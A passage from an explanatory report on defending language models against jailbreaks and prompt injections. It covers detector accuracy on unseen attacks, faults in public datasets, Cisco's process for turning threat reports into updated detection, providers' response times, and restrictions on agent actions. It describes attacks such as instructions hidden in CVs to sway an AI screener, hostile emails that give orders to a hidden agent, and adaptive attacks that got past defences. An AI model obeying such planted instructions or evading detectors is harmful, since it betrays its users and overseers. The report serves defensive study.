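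The other 900 or so came from the forum collection by Shen and colleagues. Piet and colleagues had to relabel it by hand, because many prompts marked as jailbreaks were role-playing stories or worked for only one request. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

For the JailbreakChat prompts, Piet and colleagues also counted a jailbreak as new on the day its votes peaked and ignored the time before that. The test therefore did not measure whether detectors missed the early uses, when a defender would know least. The data also exclude attacks spread over several messages and attackers who adapt to the detector. Real attacks could therefore change faster than these did, and a late update could do more harm.

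### Attacks from a source left out of training

A detector trained on recent data can still be weak if the data are narrow. Most researchers mix several public datasets, train on part of the mixture and test on the rest. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared this with a harder test, in which he left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. He used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, which included jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text.

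Fomin's detector scores a prompt by applying a simple formula to the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes the prompt. He measured its performance with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was 0.996 in the usual test, where the detector had been trained on the same datasets, and 0.912 in the harder test, where it had not. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165 from the usual test to the harder one.

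The loss varied greatly between the six datasets that come with their own test prompts:

| Dataset | Accuracy when it was in training | Accuracy when left out | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

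The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so small differences between them mean little. The Enron dataset consists entirely of harmless business emails, and when Fomin left it out of the training data, the detector flagged about one in six of them. Some of the remaining datasets contain emails with planted instructions, so the detector may have learned to treat email itself as suspicious. Training on a narrow range of harmless data can therefore be as damaging as training on a narrow range of attacks.

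Fomin suspects that detectors partly learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of his datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognising which of these datasets a prompt came from reveals whether it is an attack. He trained another classifier to guess a prompt's dataset from the same internal numbers, and it was right 89% of the time. This doesn't prove that the shortcut causes the loss of accuracy, because accuracy also fell on datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts, and removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the result.

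Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some prompts more weight in training. The best improved the results by 0.7 percentage points and the worst reduced them by 1.75. Defenders therefore can't rely on these remedies to make up for a missing source of attacks.

It is also hard to predict how much worse a detector will do on attacks it wasn't trained on. Fomin's detector was not trained on InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in the output of software tools. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in that dataset with one language model, but none with a smaller model from another family.

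Two existing detectors from Meta also missed most indirect prompt injections. PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of them and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. LlamaGuard caught 27.4% and wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts, though it is meant for harmful requests, and it caught 97.4% of those. Fomin's own detector caught 53.1% of the indirect injections and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Fomin works for the security company Zenity, but he has published his code and used public datasets, so others can check the comparison.

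### Newly written prompts

Holding out a public dataset doesn't ensure that a commercial detector is tested on unseen attacks if its maker may already have trained on that dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available detectors on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The most accurate detector overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 percentage points.

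These figures measure accuracy, which depends on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. A detector that never flagged anything would have zero recall on both sets, but its accuracy would be 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points.

The mixture can't explain all of Qwen3Guard's fall, however. Its 33.8% accuracy means it classified 49 of the new prompts correctly, so it caught at most 36% of the 135 new attacks, even if all 49 were attacks. It made about 117 mistakes on the public prompts, so it caught at least 85% of the roughly 800 public attacks, even if every mistake was a missed attack. Its recall therefore fell by about 49 points or more.

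Young suggests that the detectors had trained on the public prompts. The new prompts may instead have been harder. Many presented a harmful request as academic research or ordinary business, which makes it less obvious than a typical jailbreak from a forum. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts of the same kinds as the public ones. The results also have a margin of error of about eight points because there were only 145 new prompts.

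A small gap doesn't mean a detector is good, since one that performs badly on public prompts has less room to get worse. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and an Nvidia detector also sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

### Faults in the public datasets

Many defenders who lack their own attack data train and test detectors on public prompt datasets. The review by Krawczyk and colleagues sorts these datasets into three groups: use, use with caution, and avoid. It takes its ratings from *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a blog post by HiddenLayer, a security company that makes its own detector. The ratings are therefore one company's professional opinion, even though they appear in two publications.

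| Dataset | Prompts | Rating | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifire | 5,000 | Recommended | Mostly English |
| xxz224 | 3,750 | Recommended | No labels |
| yanismiraoui | about 1,000 | Recommended | No labels, simple attacks |
| Deepset | 662 | Use with caution | Mostly attempts to get politically biased answers |
| HackAPrompt | 602,000 | Not recommended | No labels, narrow aim |
| Mosscap | 280,000 | Not recommended | No labels, narrow aim, much repetition |
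| geekyrakshit | 535,000 | Not recommended | Some prompts marked harmless are not |

A large dataset is not necessarily a good one. Many of the prompts in HackAPrompt, a dataset from a hacking contest, are meant to make a model print one particular phrase. A detector could learn to look for that phrase and score well without being much use against theft. Repeated prompts can also inflate scores, because recognising one common prompt can count as hundreds of successes.

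HiddenLayer criticises HackAPrompt for lacking labels but recommends two datasets that also lack them. Missing labels matter more when a dataset mixes attacks with harmless text than when every prompt is an attack. HiddenLayer describes Mosscap as such a mixture, yet Fomin counted all of its prompts as attacks. Some of the 20.6% that his detector "missed" may have been harmless, so its true recall on Mosscap may have been higher than 79.4%.

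The geekyrakshit collection reportedly contains unacceptable prompts marked as harmless, which would train a detector to let them through. The opposite error, marking harmless prompts as hostile, would train it to block ordinary customers.

HiddenLayer also warns that these datasets go out of date. Companies train detectors on well-known attacks, so a test on the same attacks overstates recall. To check its ratings, HiddenLayer sent samples from four datasets to three language models and counted refusals. The models refused HackAPrompt's prompts less often than the attacks in two recommended datasets, which suggests that the models detected less of a threat in them. HiddenLayer notes that this check is rough, because a model doesn't refuse an attack that succeeds against it.

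### How much one example can do

Defenders may not need a large dataset if they can learn from the first few examples of a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* with six jailbreak methods. They gave the defence one successful example of each method and had a language model write similar prompts for other forbidden requests, with 1,000 attempts per method. They then trained an existing detector on the results and on harmless prompts.

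This reduced the attackers' success rate on new attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6% across three language models, and by 93.6% on variants the detector had not seen. If half of all attempts had succeeded before, 0.2% of attacks of the familiar kind and 3.2% of the variants would succeed afterwards.

The generated prompts accounted for much of the improvement. When Peng and colleagues only repeated the one real example, 12% of familiar and unfamiliar attacks combined succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated prompts. They also had a language model write text patterns, much like signatures, to block the attacks. These patterns worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effectiveness on the variants than the trained detector did.

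The variants were still fairly close to the originals. For example, one method disguised a request with a simple code, and its variant used Morse code. Five months after *Rapid Response* came out, Piet and colleagues tested a much larger change, from the forum jailbreaks of 2023 to AutoDAN or GCG. The two studies suggest that one example can protect against many versions of a method but not against a different type of method.

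Peng and colleagues found only a small increase in refusals of harmless prompts. However, they used WildChat both to train the detector and to measure refusals, so a business whose customers write differently from WildChat users could see a larger increase. They also assumed that someone would notice a successful jailbreak, and did not measure how long that would take. If a single answer could cause great harm, even a quick update would come too late.

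They also warned that attackers who know how the defence responds might design attacks around it. Fomin cites later work by Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 got past twelve recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. Such attackers would keep changing their methods, so a defender would need to repeat the update many times.

These results show that a single real example is valuable. When a company describes a jailbreak in a public report but withholds the prompt, other defenders have to write their own example from the description. Peng and colleagues didn't test whether a detector trained on such examples works as well.

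### Why rare attacks make wrong labels expensive

In the benchmark by Piet and colleagues, about one prompt in six is an attack. Attacks on most services are probably much rarer, and this changes what a false positive rate means in practice. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them.
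- 999,900 are harmless, and the detector wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

The detector raises about 1,090 alarms, of which 90, or roughly 8%, are real. In general, if p is the share of requests that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The same detector gives very different results as attacks become rarer. The middle row below uses WildChat, where Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts. They read only the prompts that had produced a harmful answer, so the true number may be higher.

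| Share of requests that are attacks | Real alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 6 (the benchmark) | 149,000 | 830 | 99% |
| About 1 in 365 (WildChat) | 2,470 | 1,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 (the example) | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

Better recall hardly helps in the last row. Even if the detector caught every attack, only 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless requests.

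Such low rates require very accurate labels. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe a detection system at Cisco and say that a labelling error above the desired false positive rate would be "unworkable". Suppose engineers test a detector on 100,000 prompts marked as harmless, but 500 are really attacks. The detector correctly flags 450 of the 500 and wrongly flags about 100 of the rest. The test counts all 550 as false alarms, so the false positive rate appears to be 0.55% instead of 0.1%. The engineers might then raise the threshold unnecessarily and let more attacks through.

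False positives can ruin the training data. If a labelling tool wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless requests as attacks, a million requests will produce about 5,000 false examples and at most 100 real ones. About 98% of the "attacks" the next detector learns from would be harmless.

Careful labelling by people is slow because attacks are so rare. At ten seconds per request, reading a million requests to find 100 attacks would take nearly 2,800 hours. Reading only the 1,090 alarms would take about three hours, but reviewers would not see the ten attacks that the detector missed, which would be the most useful for training. An outside report of a new attack can help by showing reviewers what to search for.

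The good results for self-labelling may also not hold when attacks are rare. In the benchmark, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 20 false attack labels alongside almost 3,900 correct ones. If only one request in 10,000 were an attack, the same rate would produce about ten false labels for every real attack. Piet and colleagues didn't test their method with attacks that rare.

### Comparing the sources of intelligence

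These experiments show that training on old or narrow data can reduce a detector's recall. None of them compares detectors trained on information from catalogues, papers and company reports, so they don't show which of these a defender with limited time should read first. They also rely on public or generated prompts, because privacy rules keep researchers from testing on providers' traffic.

A company such as Cisco may have the records to compare intelligence sources and detector updates. Its system collects new papers, security blogs, vulnerability databases and vendors' reports every night, and scores sources for credibility. Swanda and colleagues do not report how many attacks each source helped Cisco's detectors catch, or how much recall rose after an update.

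An outside team could run the experiment on a smaller scale. It could choose a date, such as 1 January 2026, and train three copies of one detector, each only on what a different type of source had published by then. It would set all three to the same false positive rate and test them on attacks first recorded in the next six months. A catalogue entry usually describes a technique without giving many examples, so the team would have to generate training prompts from the description, using the same method for every source. A fourth copy, trained on all the sources together, would show how much the sources overlap.

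## How defenders turn a report into updated detection

In the invented case of the CVs, the first public report appeared on day 61, and the firm deployed an updated detector on day 75. Few companies explain what they do between a report and an update. Swanda and colleagues did so in September 2025 for Cisco, which sells detectors to companies that run AI applications. They assume that attackers can get past any detector, so they designed Cisco's system mainly for fast updates.

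### One report's path through Cisco's system

Suppose a security blog describes the CV attack. Every night, Cisco's software collects what its sources have published in the past 24 hours, so a report that appears at a random time waits 12 hours on average. The software removes duplicates and compares each text with a list of priorities. The list scores each model and technique, with higher scores for more likely targets and more damaging techniques. Its categories correspond to entries in ATLAS and OWASP's Top 10. Staff can also add a temporary priority for 30, 60 or 90 days.

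If the report scores above a threshold, it joins a queue for a human analyst. Otherwise it goes into an archive. When the analyst opens the report, a language model drafts a summary that explains the attack, gives an example and assesses whether a signature could detect it. The analyst checks the draft against the blog post and looks for similar attacks in earlier reports, since Cisco's detectors may already catch this one.

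If they don't, the analyst can write a rule in YARA, a tool that security teams first used to recognise malware. A YARA rule combines text patterns with conditions. For the CV attack, it might flag a document that contains both a phrase addressed to an AI system and a request for a high ranking. Software suggests patterns, but a person writes the rule.

Cisco also prepares training data for its classifiers. Engineers add the new technique to a program that applies it to a stored collection of hostile requests. For the CV attack, the program could hide differently worded instructions in CVs for many kinds of job and produce thousands of examples before Cisco sees a second real attack.

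Cisco tests signatures and retrained classifiers on a large store of prompts, which includes public datasets, generated attacks, translations and prompts from customers who allow it. For other customers, Cisco has to use generated or older prompts, which may differ from what those customers' users write.

### Why a signature can go out sooner

Cisco tests and releases a new signature in three stages. It first runs the signature on every stored prompt and lists the prompts that the old and new sets of rules treat differently. Only the rules have changed, so an engineer can trace each difference to a rule. Next, a trial system runs the complete detector with the new signature. This is quick because the trained classifiers have not changed, so Cisco can reuse their stored scores. Finally, Cisco releases the signature to customers gradually.

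A retrained classifier is riskier because its answer may change on any prompt, even one unrelated to the new attack. After training on thousands of hostile CVs, for example, it might start to block honest job applications. Cisco therefore runs the new version alongside the old one in "shadow mode", where it scores requests but blocks nothing. Staff compare the two versions, write signatures to correct systematic mistakes, and move customers over in groups. This takes "several days to weeks".

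Part of that time goes on collecting enough data to compare the new classifier with the old one. Suppose a customer sends 10,000 harmless requests a day. If the old classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them and the new one flags 0.15%, they will raise about 10 and 15 false alarms a day. Chance alone makes these counts vary by three or four from day to day, so one day's figures aren't enough to tell which classifier is better. After a week the totals would be about 70 and 105, and the difference would be clear.

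Security companies have good reason to be careful with updates. Swanda and colleagues cite several that caused disastrous numbers of false alarms. One in 2012 made Sophos's antivirus program treat its own updater as malware and quarantine the updater's files, which prevented the program from downloading new signatures.

A signature is less useful once attackers reword the attack, a weakness Peng and colleagues found in their automatically written text patterns. Cisco therefore uses signatures temporarily while it retrains its classifiers.

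### How Cisco decides what to read first

Cisco ranks reports with this formula:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the technique, M is the priority of the affected models or applications, S is the credibility of the source, and E is the ease of implementation. The weights add up to 3, so P is a weighted average that runs from 0 to 5.

The definitions of T and M overlap. Swanda and colleagues define T as the average priority of the affected models and techniques, but M also covers the affected models, and elsewhere they describe T as covering only techniques. Whether a report is read can depend on which definition is used. Suppose a technique with a priority of 5 affects a model with a priority of 1, and S and E are both 3. P is 3.3 if T covers only techniques but 2.7 if T averages the two priorities, which would exclude the report under a threshold of 3.

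E also combines several factors, including how easily attackers could use the technique, how likely they are to use it, whether a signature could catch it, and whether example data exist. An attack that no signature can catch presumably scores lower, so analysts may get to it later, even though it needs the slower kind of update.

Source credibility has as much weight as the technique. The two reports below describe the same attack:

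| Source | T | M | S | E | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Trusted report | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 |

Cisco doesn't publish its threshold. If it were 3.5, the preprint would go into the archive and the trusted report into the queue. A preprint with S at 1 would need an average of 4.75 on the other factors to reach that threshold, while a report with S at 5 would need only 2.75. If a trusted blog covered the preprint 40 days later, analysts would start work on the attack 40 days late, even though their archive already held a description of it. An analyst who noticed the preprint could add it to the queue by hand.

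Cisco gives preprints low credibility because nobody has reviewed them and some are purely theoretical. Analysts have limited time, and researchers have published many attacks that nobody has yet seen criminals use. A signature for an attack that nobody uses can also block harmless requests without stopping any attacks.

Lack of peer review is an odd reason to rank preprints below blogs and company reports, which aren't peer reviewed either. The preprint that introduced indirect prompt injection came out well before the first known use outside research, so a defender who archived it would have lost most of the warning. Defenders can also often check a preprint's credibility themselves. If it includes example prompts, software could try them on a test model the same night and raise the preprint's score if they work. A low starting score for preprints would be reasonable with such a check,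 but otherwise a preprint's chance of attention depends too much on whether someone better known repeats its findings.

### What a delay costs

A simple model can estimate how many attacks a defender misses because of a late update. Suppose attackers use a technique r times a day for H days. The detector's recall is a until the defender updates it after L days, and b from then on:

missed attacks = r[(1 − a)L + (1 − b)(H − L)]

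With invented values of 100 attacks a day, a recall of 0.3 before the update and 0.9 after it, and a period of 90 days, a delay of 7 days gives:

100 × [0.7 × 7 + 0.1 × 83] = 1,320 missed attacks

With a delay of 60 days, the defender misses 4,500 attacks. Each extra day of delay adds r(b − a), or 60, missed attacks. Even with an immediate update, the defender would miss 900, because the new detector isn't perfect.

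In the same calculation, a defender who receives a retrained classifier on day 21 misses 2,160 attacks. Adding a temporary signature that raises recall to 0.6 on day 2 reduces the total to 1,590.

The model assumes that attacks arrive at a constant rate, that every missed attack does equal harm and that attackers don't react to the update. It also assumes that recall changes only at the update, although detectors gradually get worse without retraining. It leaves out false alarms as well. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a hurried update that raised the false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points would block 500 more of them every day to catch 60 more attacks. A few days of testing may well be worth the attacks missed in the meantime.

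The constant rate is probably the least realistic assumption. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect a pretend bank account with written instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. Players could read every attack on their own account. When they reused an attack within two weeks of losing to it, they did so on the first day 81% of the time.

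That figure measures how fast individual players copied an attack, not how long the attack circulated in the game, but it suggests that use of a new attack may be heaviest at the start. The table compares the constant rate with a hypothetical case in which half of the 9,000 attacks come in the first week and the rest are spread evenly.

| Delay before the update | Missed at a constant rate | Missed with half in the first week |
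|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 960 | about 1,290 |
| 7 days | 1,320 | 3,600 |
| 60 days | 4,500 | about 5,320 |

If attacks come early, a week's delay already does a lot of harm, and further delay adds less. The first weeks matter less when attackers adopt a technique slowly, as they seem to have done with indirect prompt injection, so a defender has time to test more carefully.

The game also gives a rough idea of how much an update helps. Closely related attacks succeeded 52% of the time before players changed a defence that had just failed, and 22% afterwards. Their success against other players hardly changed, and where a player left the defence alone, 55% of later attacks succeeded. Different accounts contributed to the before and after rates, and in the 203 cases that allowed a complete comparison with other players, the improvement was 24.5 percentage points. At 100 attacks a day, each day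 of delay would then add about 25 missed attacks instead of 60. Players were rewriting instructions to a model, though, and a company that retrains a classifier could see a larger or smaller improvement.

A report can also lead to more attacks. Within a week, players in the game had reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that they hadn't received. Chen and colleagues suggest that security tools could describe a technique without giving its full text, though this would leave other defenders without a real example to train on. The risk may be smaller when a report goes to security staff, because the game rewarded players for attacking each other and most reuse came from players who were already active attackers.

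### The response times that providers publish

Model providers can retrain the model as well as the detectors around it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some details of how they respond to new attacks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs as it answers. Slower, more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards and can find jailbreaks that the first ones missed. Anthropic also pays outside testers $1,500 to $26,000 for a jailbreak that works on many questions, and hires threat intelligence companies to watch forums and black markets.

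Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that a completely new defence would take weeks to months. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it says it aims to strengthen the classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on how serious the threat is.

Anthropic also tested its retraining on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system. It trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half, where the attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. False positives on harmless test sets, such as difficult biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into service could take days, so most of the delay comes from release, as at Cisco. Both halves of the data came from the same testing,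 so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than future attacks will.

Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak of this kind to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each fix takes five days, that allows one new public jailbreak every 25 to 50 days. The 2025 report does not record how often such jailbreaks were actually available.

In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about safeguards against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and some to retrain classifiers. OpenAI doesn't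 say how long each of these fixes took.

Two more intervals come from security companies that reported flaws to OpenAI. Aurascape reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode in August 2025. Zenity found AgentForger, a flaw that let an attacker give orders to a hidden agent by email, according to SecurityWeek journalist Townsend.

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, adjusted classifier | often 1 to 10 days (plan) |
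| Anthropic, new type of defence | weeks to months (plan) |
| OpenAI, flaws found by CAISI | within one business day |
| OpenAI, flaw found by Aurascape | within two weeks |
| OpenAI, AgentForger | 4 days, from 4 to 8 June 2026 |
| Cisco, retrained classifier | several days to weeks |
| Cisco, signature | no figure |

These times don't show which company is fastest. OpenAI's three cases are individual product flaws, which engineers may be able to correct in ordinary code, while Anthropic and Cisco describe the usual time for updating a classifier. All three OpenAI cases also started with a private report from experts who could explain the attack. None of the figures include the extra time a provider needs to recognise a new jailbreak when it has to find it in its own traffic. Companies also have more reason to announce a fix that took one day than one that took four months, like Microsoft's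 fix for EchoLeak.

OpenAI also searches for new attacks itself. In December 2025, it said that it had retrained the agent in its Atlas browser after its own automated testing uncovered a new class of prompt injections. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the test system uses language models that learn by trial and error to plan attacks over many steps. OpenAI later trained its model GPT-5.6 on attacks from an automated tester described in its *GPT‑Red*. If real attackers devise similar attacks, the defence will be in place before they first use them. This testing doesn't depend on outside reports, but it can only prepare a model for attacks that the tester can find.

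Cisco publishes no detection rates and no measured time from report to signature. Swanda and colleagues say that use by customers has "validated the platform's effectiveness", but give no figures. Cisco's software can add a short delay at the start of the process, but outsiders cannot tell how long reports wait in the analysts' queue. The company probably has the data, since it gives each signature release its own identifier and keeps a full history of changes. Publishing even the median time for the past hundred signatures would make the system much easier to judge.

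The game provides measured response times, though only for amateurs. Of the players who came back within a week of a successful attack, 32% had changed their defence within an hour and 78% within the week. But only 27% of attacked accounts had owners who came back that soon, so 21% of successful attacks led to a new defence within a week. A small company could have the same problem if nobody checks its chatbot, however quickly its supplier publishes updates.

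### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Defenders can also follow OWASP's advice to restrict what a deceived model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a strict version in which, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any harmful action. For example, an assistant that has opened an email from a stranger could still draft a reply but not send anything. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Swanda and colleagues mention, similarly borrows methods that keep an ordinary program to the sequence of steps its developer allowed.

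The restriction's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it works the same way on a new wording, an unfamiliar language or a technique that nobody has reported yet. In the invented example with a constant rate, suppose a fifth of the missed attacks would make an assistant send out private data, and a restriction on sending blocks nine in ten of those. With the restriction and a 60-day delay in updating the detector, 90 attacks would cause a leak, compared with 264 with no restriction and a one-week delay.

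OpenAI has accepted that detection and retraining won't be enough, saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Atlas therefore asks users to confirm high-impact actions (CIOL, *How ChatGPT Atlas Is Being Hardened Against Prompt Injection Attacks*). This is weaker than making those actions impossible, because someone who approves 50 harmless requests a day may approve a hostile one without reading it.

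Restrictions make products less useful. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* deliberately gives up on agents that can do any task, because they are unlikely to offer reliable protection while they depend on current language models. A customer who bought an assistant to answer routine email may not want one that can only write drafts. Strict detectors have a similar drawback, and Anthropic acknowledges that many users of its model Fable have complained that the safeguards are too broad. But a company can choose its restrictions when it designs the product, and doesn't have to revise them each time someone invents a new prompt.

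Restricting what a model can do requires defenders to identify every action that could do harm. In EchoLeak, confidential data left the company when a browser loaded an image, which a developer might not have thought of as sending anything. Restrictions can also have flaws. CAISI's testers at first thought that ChatGPT Agent's security measures made the flaws they had found useless to an attacker. They then combined those flaws with an attack on the model and got past the measures in about half of their attempts. Defenders who rely on restrictions therefore still need news of such flaws, though public catalogues handle these better than they handle jailbreaks.

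Some attacks cause harm through the model's output alone, so restricting its other actions does not prevent them. For example, a jailbroken chatbot can explain how to make a weapon, or a spam filter can accept a hostile message. Even if an employer allows its CV screener only to rank applicants, a hidden instruction could still put the wrong person first.
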